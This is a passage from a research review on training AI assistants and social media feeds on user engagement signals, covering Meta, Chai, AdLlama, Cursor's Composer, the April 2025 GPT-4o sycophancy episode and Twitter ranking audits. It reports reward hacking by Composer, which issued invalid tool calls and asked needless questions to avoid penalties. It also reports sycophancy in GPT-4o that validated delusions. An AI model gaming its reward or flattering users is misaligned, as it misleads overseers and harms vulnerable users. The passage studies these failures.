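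The correlation comes from models that were not trained to raise the predicted score. For the two models that were, the average predicted score rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The predictor ranked the two correctly but overestimated both gains, as expected when a model has learned to exploit the predictor's errors. However, both predictions fall within the trial's margins of error, which treat every prompt as independent.

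Later work at Meta shows that such a predictor can fail suddenly. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a model to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours, then checked whether its average score for a candidate assistant forecast engagement in week-long A/B tests. The score did reasonably well on 286 comparisons from earlier tests, clearly pointing in the wrong direction only eight times. On the next 90 comparisons, it made 32 firm predictions. None was correct, and 22 were in the wrong direction. On the 113 after that, it was right 24 times and pointed in the wrong direction 31 times.

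All 53 wrong-direction errors came from comparing two models of different capability tiers. Li and colleagues had already built a second predictor that combined the score with a few other facts known in advance, including which model belonged to the higher tier. On the last 113 comparisons, this predictor was right 58 times and never predicted the wrong direction. They use it to choose which candidates to test live, but do not train on it. A company that had trained on the raw score could have pushed its assistant in the wrong direction while the score kept rising.

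The contrast with hearts is probably partly because a heart is an immediate reaction to a reply, while a return visit also depends on what else the user has to do that day. Han and colleagues caution that retention is much harder to model than hearts.

### Conversation length and return visits

Some companies have nevertheless trained models directly on continued use. An early example is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. A small reward model then picked the best of four drafts for each reply, a method called best-of-N selection, and the chatbot itself was not trained on user reactions.

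The main experiment compared three reward models. One predicted whether the conversation would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. For thirty days, new users talked with either a chatbot that used one of these models or the plain chatbot.

| Reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users active on day 30 |
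|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Accept the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward for continuing produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. The reward for accepted replies barely lengthened conversations but raised retention by about twice as much. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, using conversation length as a stand-in for return visits would have meant picking the worst of the three rewards for retention. A conversation can continue because the last message ended in a question, whereas a request for a new reply is fairly direct evidence that the user disliked the old one.

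Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the top rating of four stars 84% of the time, so a top rating contained little information. Selecting replies likely to get four stars lengthened conversations by about 1%, which is within the margin of error. Selecting replies likely to get at least two or three stars lengthened them by 9 or 10%. For this app, avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding the best ones.

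The trial by Irvine and colleagues is good evidence that selecting replies for engagement increases engagement. They did not analyse the content of the selected replies, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot became more flattering, more dramatic or just more coherent. For a weak model like GPT-J, better coherence may well explain much of the increase.

Nie and colleagues tracked the content of replies while they optimised Meta's chat characters for engagement. Seven of the eight versions they released to the public did better in week-long tests than the version in use, by up to 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in depth. Over the series of fifteen versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Average reply length stayed between roughly 50 and 65 tokens (word fragments).

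The change is in the same direction as in the heart trial, but here annotators' preferences supplied the main reward, so one can't attribute the warmer tone to user signals. The engagement gains also had other causes. Generating pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate test, and breadth rose by a further 2.1% in the version that began sending pictures without being asked.

One version, the twelfth, failed in its live test, where depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. According to the team's reward models, it had beaten its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations but in only 43.7% on internal ones. The researchers concluded that they had optimized the model to a point where the reward model's predictions were unreliable. They now aim for a predicted win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

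Emoji use had also risen sharply by then, and they cut it back in later versions. But the rise had begun with the eleventh version, which increased depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone are unlikely to explain the failure.

### Clicks on advertisements

Meta has also trained a language model on clicks, the signal that feeds have used for years. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that suggests variations on an advertiser's text.

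Unlike hearts, the training data included comparisons, because advertisers had long tested several texts with the same picture and target audience. The researchers could therefore pair two texts and mark the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks per view) as preferred, as an annotator would. A reward model trained on single texts and their click-through rates was worse at ranking similar texts than one trained on pairs. This suggests that a reward model trained on hearts may also struggle to rank similar texts.

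The training objective was the usual one with an added penalty on length, because the model otherwise tended to write overlong ads.

For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 advertisers in the United States received suggestions either from AdLlama or from a model that had only learned to imitate a set of curated ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (about 3.3%, compared with 3.1%). The 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, but not more ads, which suggests they liked what it proposed.

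Users could click on an ad only after an advertiser had approved its wording. A business with a reputation to protect might reject a lurid text that could have won clicks. A chat assistant has no such intermediary between the model and the user.

The trial can't show whether AdLlama's texts became more sensational or less accurate, because Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues measured clicks, not content. They acknowledge that creativity and tone need separate attention, and that they used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to make a good training signal. The simulated sales experiment by El and Zou found small increases in misrepresentation. Comparing AdLlama's claims with the advertisers' original texts would have tested for this in a real market. AdLlama also learned from past ads in a single round, so nobody knows what would happen if the next version learned from AdLlama's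 own successful ads.

### A coding model in continuous training

Cursor runs the fastest loop of this kind on Composer, the coding model built into its code editor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company gathers users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the result. One cycle takes about five hours.

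Because of this speed, nearly all the reactions are to the model in training rather than an earlier one. Nie and colleagues also found that recent data helps. In their A/B test, a model trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version had 10.6% greater engagement depth than one trained on prompts from conversations with older versions.

Jackson and colleagues report that in Cursor's own A/B tests, the new version of the model made edits that stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. The new version also responded with 10.3% less delay, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction. On the Chai app, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

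The account is most useful for its two examples of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands with which a model reads a file or runs a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, and Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success scores 1 point, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0, then a proper attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, which is worse than the 0 for an invalid command. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

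In the second hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Some questions are welcome when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. The company noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

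Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such hacks more likely but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulated test just gets a higher score, while real users with work to do won't put up with it. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must make the model better. This is true by definition, but such a reward is hard to design. Both hacks exploited the way Cursor converted reactions into rewards, and the company discovered the second one through its own monitoring.

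Their argument is more convincing for code than for conversation. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and by then the user may have seen whether the code works. Someone who gets bad but flattering advice about a quarrel may see no reason to complain for weeks.

### The same habit under different signals

How often a model asks users questions depends on the feedback signal used in training, and none of the three signals here measures whether a question was worth asking. Training on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions because users gave hearts to messages that ended a conversation. Cursor's reward increased the number of questions because asking one delayed a possible penalty. A reward for continued conversation should also encourage questions, though Irvine and colleagues did not check this.

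Han and colleagues, Nie and colleagues and the team at Cursor all examined their models' output and found patterns they had not intended. In the trials of Chai's chatbot and AdLlama, the researchers reported only how people responded, so the lack of reported side effects is weak evidence that there were none.

None of the trials tested for drift toward anger or contempt. Rewarding hearts is unlikely to cause it, since few people would put one on a reply that infuriated them. Rewarding continued conversation or clicks could more plausibly cause it, because a furious user who keeps typing counts the same as a delighted one. Irvine and colleagues published the conversations they used to train their reward models, along with how long each one lasted, so anyone could check whether hostile chatbot replies tend to keep people talking.

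## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The update is the best-documented case of a released assistant going wrong after its developer gave user ratings more influence. OpenAI published two accounts. Journalists have added details from employees, many of them unnamed, and people suing the company have made further allegations. The accounts differ on a few points relevant to the cause.

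### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users quickly noticed the change in personality. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised.

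Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to curb the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much attention to "short-term feedback".

On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, which added that the update had gone beyond flattery and had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Anger is notable because the live trials at other companies did not look for it. But OpenAI gave no examples or counts, and the users may well have been angry already. An assistant that agrees with everyone also agrees with angry people, so the list doesn't show that users rewarded anger for its own sake.

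### How user reactions got in

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between chats) and the freshness of the training data, among others. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

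The company now believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. It has not described the primary signal, so outsiders can't tell whether it came from annotators, written principles or something else.

OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' preferences before the April update. *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article from February 2026 carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, cites people involved in the training who said researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. The April update therefore added a second user signal.

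Users' reactions also helped decide which version OpenAI released. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidates with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users. Four employees said that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. In early 2023, the company had hired an audience measurement firm to track usage. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, recalled that this was controversial at the time because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered.

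Even without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the A/B test could have selected for flattery. That would depend on how much the final candidate models differed in flattery, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

### The warning that OpenAI overruled

HH did well on OpenAI's offline tests. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A model that tells a well-meaning user that a bad plan is brilliant could pass all of them. OpenAI's written guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

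The warning came from people who talked to the model. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Employees, however, told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

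These accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Perhaps the testers' formal reports were vaguer than their conversations. OpenAI concedes that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Either way, the company trusted good user data over the doubts of a few specialists, which it has since called the wrong decision.

It is less obvious why the people in the A/B test liked a model that the public then ridiculed. OpenAI said the test lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy in enough detail. One possible reason is that each person saw only their own conversations, and someone who hears that their business idea is excellent may believe it. After the release, users could compare screenshots and see ChatGPT giving the same praise to a business idea based on soggy cereal.

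The people who complained may also have been unrepresentative. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and some were baiting the chatbot into absurd answers for fun. OpenAI says it monitored user feedback over the weekend, but it has published no ratings or return rates from then. Most users may have kept giving HH a thumbs up while the company prepared to withdraw it.

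Cursor's developers argue that real users won't tolerate a model that games its reward. The April episode partly supports this, since users objected within two days. But they objected in public, and the signals OpenAI had used to train and choose the model might never have shown the problem.

### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI told users that they were getting an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". That version was a late-March update, known internally as GG, which Altman had also just criticised. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes a post in which he wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

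The thumbs reward is therefore a poor explanation for the whole problem. If OpenAI introduced it in late April, it can't have made the March version sycophantic. The side-by-side choices, annotators' preferences, or deliberate work on ChatGPT's personality might have. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had spent years turning what the New York Times calls a prudent robot into a warm, empathetic friend.

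Some signs of trouble also predate HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The late April changes can explain at most the difference between GG and HH. How much of GG's own sycophancy came from user signals is a separate question, and probably a more important one, because hundreds of millions of people kept using GG.

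### Which change was responsible

OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the combined changes had looked beneficial alone and "may have played a part". The New York Times gave a more definite cause, reporting that the teams that examined HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

An invented example shows why examining the released model alone can't settle this. Suppose a model flattered users without good reason in 10% of its replies, and three changes, including the thumbs reward, each multiplied the odds of doing so by 1.3. Any one change would raise the rate to about 13%, which a tester might not notice, but all three would raise it to about 20%. If instead the thumbs reward multiplied the odds by 2.2 and the other two changes did nothing, the rate would also be about 20%. Users would see the same amount of flattery in both cases, but removing the thumbs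 reward would undo the whole increase in the second case and only part of it in the first.

Researchers tell such cases apart by ablation, which means retraining the model with one change left out. A complete comparison of three changes takes eight versions, one for each combination. OpenAI has not published an ablation. It may have some of the data, since its engineers built many candidates trained in different ways, but those candidates could differ in too many respects for anyone to isolate the effect of each change.

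Memory may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made it worse, but has no evidence of a broad effect. Notes on a user give a model more information about what that user believes and wants to hear, and in simulations by Williams and colleagues, such notes helped a model identify the users it could mislead. A simpler explanation could also be enough for GPT-4o, since someone who has told ChatGPT about a pet theory for weeks may get agreement that a stranger would not.

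The Meta trial of heart reactions is much better evidence about cause because it varied only the weight on hearts, although the drift it produced was milder. The GPT-4o episode adds evidence that a company with extensive testing can release a badly sycophantic model after its users respond favorably to it.

The episode is also poor evidence about closed loops, because OpenAI withdrew HH after a few days and did not explain in either of its posts what it did with the ratings from that period. The earlier updates came closer to a loop, since OpenAI trained them on users' choices between ChatGPT's own answers, but nobody outside the company knows how sycophancy changed from one to the next.

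### Reported harms

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

Not all of this can be attributed to the April update. HH was available for less than a week, and the New York Times describes people who came back daily through the spring and summer, when GG or later models were in use. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That failure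 is different from learning to flatter, though each could make the other worse.

By February 2026, a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. According to To Vima, the victims' lawyers allege that engagement took priority over safety in GPT-4o. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was continuing to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress.

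In a later suit, described in The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, the plaintiff alleges that GPT-4o told her former partner that "powerful forces" were watching him and helped him write clinical-looking reports portraying her as disturbed and dangerous, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. If the allegations are true, the assistant's agreement with its user also harmed someone outside the conversation. The allegations do not show whether training on ratings caused that agreement.

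State governments have sued OpenAI on broader grounds. Eight attorneys general filed complaints in October 2026, and many of their claims resemble ones that Meta had recently settled over social media (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California's attorney general sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

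Counts of cases can't show how much more dangerous GPT-4o was than other models. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and says most involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default in the most popular chatbot for much of the period, so it would probably account for many cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* urges similar caution about a Wall Street Journal tally from October 2026, which links at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations. Some of these cases involved other models, and the association doesn't establish that the chatbot caused any of them.

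OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use need not be the cause, since lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more. Even so, a company that judges a model by how often people return will count some of its worst-off users as successes. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, defended the measure to the New York Times by arguing that people return to something useful. Many users surely do return for that reason, but a company can't identify them from the return rate alone.

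### GPT-5 and the demand for GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI says it cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Within days, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers.

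Some of these users surely missed the flattery, but they may have missed other things too. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. The Journal's reporters conclude that the model's popularity and its potential for harm both seem to come from its habit of building emotional connections by mirroring and encouraging people. If they are right, it will be difficult to make an assistant less sycophantic without making it colder, and ratings won't help much because they don't distinguish warmth from sycophancy.

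OpenAI tried to separate them anyway. In its notice of GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who preferred the old model's warmth and conversational style had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users of the newer models can choose a friendly style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. This is also a feedback loop, even if no one turned the complaints into a reward, because product managers acted on them. The people who complained are even more self-selected than those who tap a heart.

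Commercial pressure pushed in the same direction. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said publicly that newer models now had the improvements users had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the demand, because only paying customers could use the model and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI also retired the model because it found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

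More than 20,000 people signed petitions, most of them presumably hoping to keep the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some went further and tried to build their own versions, trained on GPT-4o's output. A trait that users like can evidently persist after the company decides to remove it.

### User signals since the rollback

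OpenAI did not promise in either of its 2025 posts to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not define the term. This may be difficult, because HH did better than the versions it was tested against on daily return as well as on preference, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received sycophantic advice were more willing to return for more advice. To measure long-term satisfaction usefully, OpenAI would probably have to ask people some time later how the advice had turned out.

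The promised changes to the release process are more concrete. OpenAI said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to expert testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and began adding sycophancy tests. If OpenAI had followed these rules in April, the testers' doubts could have stopped HH. But the company decides how much doubt is enough to block a release, and a competitor's success gives it more reason not to wait.

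In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In a memo to staff, he called for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. He also argued that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LMArena. Tangermann takes this to mean that the company was pursuing engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. "Better use of user signals" could mean that, but it could also mean learning to discount flattered users' ratings. The goal of topping LMArena is more worrying, because an expressive style seems to win votes there.

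Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a default model that draws more on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user has connected it, Gmail. Users can see some of what the model drew on and correct or delete outdated memories. If memory contributed to the April 2025 failure, it would be useful to know how this model behaves with users who have months of past chats.

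OpenAI also pays people to judge real conversations. Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT* reports on an investigation by the American outlet 404 Media, which obtained internal documents and rating guidelines. The raters read a user's request, identify its purpose and score ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7. Their guidelines are meant to limit excessive flattery, unsuitable emojis and replies in which ChatGPT poses as a person with feelings. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human ratings to improve its Claude models, drawing on data from users who have allowed it to do so.

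Instructions like these address the main weakness of a thumbs up, because a rater with no stake in the conversation can give a low score to praise that the user enjoyed. Raters still can't check whether a user's account of a quarrel is true. It is also unclear how much their scores count in training compared with users' reactions.

Newer models seem to be safer. Digital Trends reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. A company under heavy pressure to grow can evidently reduce this kind of harm. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did so by giving user signals less weight, by filtering them, or by adding stronger rewards to counteract them.

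## Audits and experiments on social media feeds

Outsiders can study social media feeds more easily than they can study AI assistants. A researcher can record the posts that a ranking model shows someone and compare them with a list of the newest posts. Feeds also contain plenty of anger and contempt, so they provide evidence on hostile reactions, which the live trials of assistants did not test.

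### Five points for anger

In 2016 Facebook let users react to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as a like. From 2017 its ranking algorithm counted each of these emoji as five likes, according to internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021). One employee warned that feeds could end up with a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

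In January 2018 Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around what it called meaningful social interactions. It said publicly that passive viewing was bad for people and contact with friends was better. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found from internal memos that Facebook was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. The new point system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji or a reshare without text, and thirty for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

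A feed scores each post with a weighted sum of predicted reactions, so changing the weight of "angry" could reorder two posts. Suppose a political post has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of an "angry", while a wedding photo has a 12% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a "love". If each emoji reaction counts as five likes, the political post scores 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.19 and the photo scores 0.12 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.17. According to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, an internal memo from January 2020 shows that Facebook had cut the weight of "angry" to 1.5. At that weight, the political post drops to 0.085, well below the photo. Facebook cut the weight to zero in September 2020.

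Reason (2021) objected that press coverage had left out "love", which had the same weight as "angry" and was about 25 times as common (11 billion clicks a week against 429 million). Overall, most of the extra points from emoji must indeed have gone to posts that people enjoyed. But posts compete within each person's feed, and Facebook's own researchers found that "angry" and "haha" reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts and false health claims. The weighting favoured strong responses, both pleasant and hostile, so it could have pushed wedding photos up one user's feed and outrage up another's.

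Comments and reshares probably mattered more than emoji, since they earned up to six times as many points. Facebook's data scientists blamed the weight given to reshares in particular, because misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Users who commented to complain about a post did not know that the algorithm would count the comment as meaningful engagement and show them more of the same, according to an internal report that CBS News reviewed.

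The people who write posts also adapted. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the new algorithm had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". These accounts agree, but they all come from people with a stake in the matter. A politician may prefer to blame an algorithm for a nasty campaign, and BuzzFeed's 13% fall in traffic in the first half of 2018 may have given its chief executive a reason to blame Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it followed clashes over Catalan independence, which could have caused the increase on their own.

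In Facebook's own tests from August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as the company had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. In repeated surveys that summer, however, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down. Data scientists later proposed removing a boost for posts likely to draw comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Facebook removed it for political and health information in spring 2020, after the change reduced the spread of false content in early tests. Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it reduced engagement.

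### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared ranked and unranked Twitter feeds for the same people, which the Facebook documents do not do. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users who followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline while hiding them from view. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that the person followed. This chronological timeline served as the baseline because it reflects whom people chose to follow, so any difference from it comes from the ranking.

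Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. They reported what the author seemed to feel, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see similar tweets on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and the right. Many took part more than once, which gave 1,730 sets of answers. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

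The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological timeline in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 | +0.31 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Author's happiness | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 | no clear difference |
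| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 | no clear difference |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | no clear difference |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more often hostile to the other political side (both by 0.24 standard deviations). They made readers feel worse about their political opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08).

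Milli and colleagues expected the ranked timeline to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms use A/B tests to find the algorithms that keep people coming back. Instead, readers felt more of all four emotions. Across tweets in general, ranking therefore favoured strong responses, both positive and negative, although for political tweets it raised only anger.

These effects are easy to overrate because they are measured in standard deviations of users' average chronological timelines, which vary far less than single tweets do. In the raw figures from the study's preprint (2023), authors' anger rose from 0.35 to 0.55 on a five-step scale that starts at 0 for "not at all". The share of tweets that attacked the other side rose from about 8.5% to 11.6%, or about three more in every hundred tweets. That may still be a lot for someone who opens the app several times a day.

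GPT-4's answers to the same questions about the tweets showed a similar pattern for emotion and hostility. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared users' timelines with tweets from the accounts they followed, and also found that Twitter amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

The participants in the audit by Milli and colleagues were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey. When the researchers analysed left-leaning and right-leaning users separately, the political effects held for both groups, except that left-leaning users did not feel clearly better about their own side. The audit compares two timelines at a single moment, so it can't show whether posts in the ranked one were getting angrier.

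### Ranking by what users say they want

Participants wanted the political tweets in their ranked timeline a little less than those in the chronological one (last row of the table). This is evidence against the explanation that people like angry tweets and Twitter's algorithm was simply finding them. The algorithm had a large pool of posts and a record of each user's behaviour, yet for political tweets it did worse on this question than simply showing the newest. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline.

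The disagreement is modest. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, the average for political tweets fell from 0.52 to 0.47, so people still wanted most of the political tweets they were shown. Stated preferences also have weaknesses. Economists often trust behaviour more than surveys because people may give answers they think make them look good, and few will tell a researcher that they enjoy reading insults between strangers.

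Milli and colleagues also tested a different ranking. They took the about twenty tweets that each person had judged, sorted them by whether the person wanted to see such tweets, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. They had not planned this analysis in advance. The resulting timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's own, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

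The drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. The timeline was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and readers felt no different about either side than they did with Twitter's ranking. Giving people what they say they want could therefore make a feed more pleasant but more one-sided.

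This problem may be fixable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not rise. With only three possible answers and about twenty tweets, ties must have been common, so the rule could affect the order of many tweets. A platform could also choose from thousands of other posts. Users might welcome civil tweets from opponents, but few were available here because Twitter's algorithm had picked about half the pool.

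Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that many companies already train models to predict how users will answer survey questions about a post. The experts also agreed that using these predictions in ranking can improve retention. Rankings still rely mostly on engagement, partly because users click far more often than they answer surveys.

### Why people engage with posts they don't want

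*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how users' clicks can differ from their considered preferences. In the model, users often act on impulse in ways they would not choose on reflection. The platform wants to make them better off but wrongly assumes that they do what they want. Because it sees only engagement, it can't distinguish impulsive choices from considered ones.

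In a simplified example with invented numbers, the first post someone reads is news from a friend and is worth 5 to them. Each later post is worth −0.5, because it is less interesting than what they would otherwise be doing. If they reflected, they would stop after the first post, but after each post there is some chance that they will read the next one on impulse.

| Chance of carrying on by impulse | Average number of posts read | Value of the visit |
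|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 92% | 12.5 | −0.75 |

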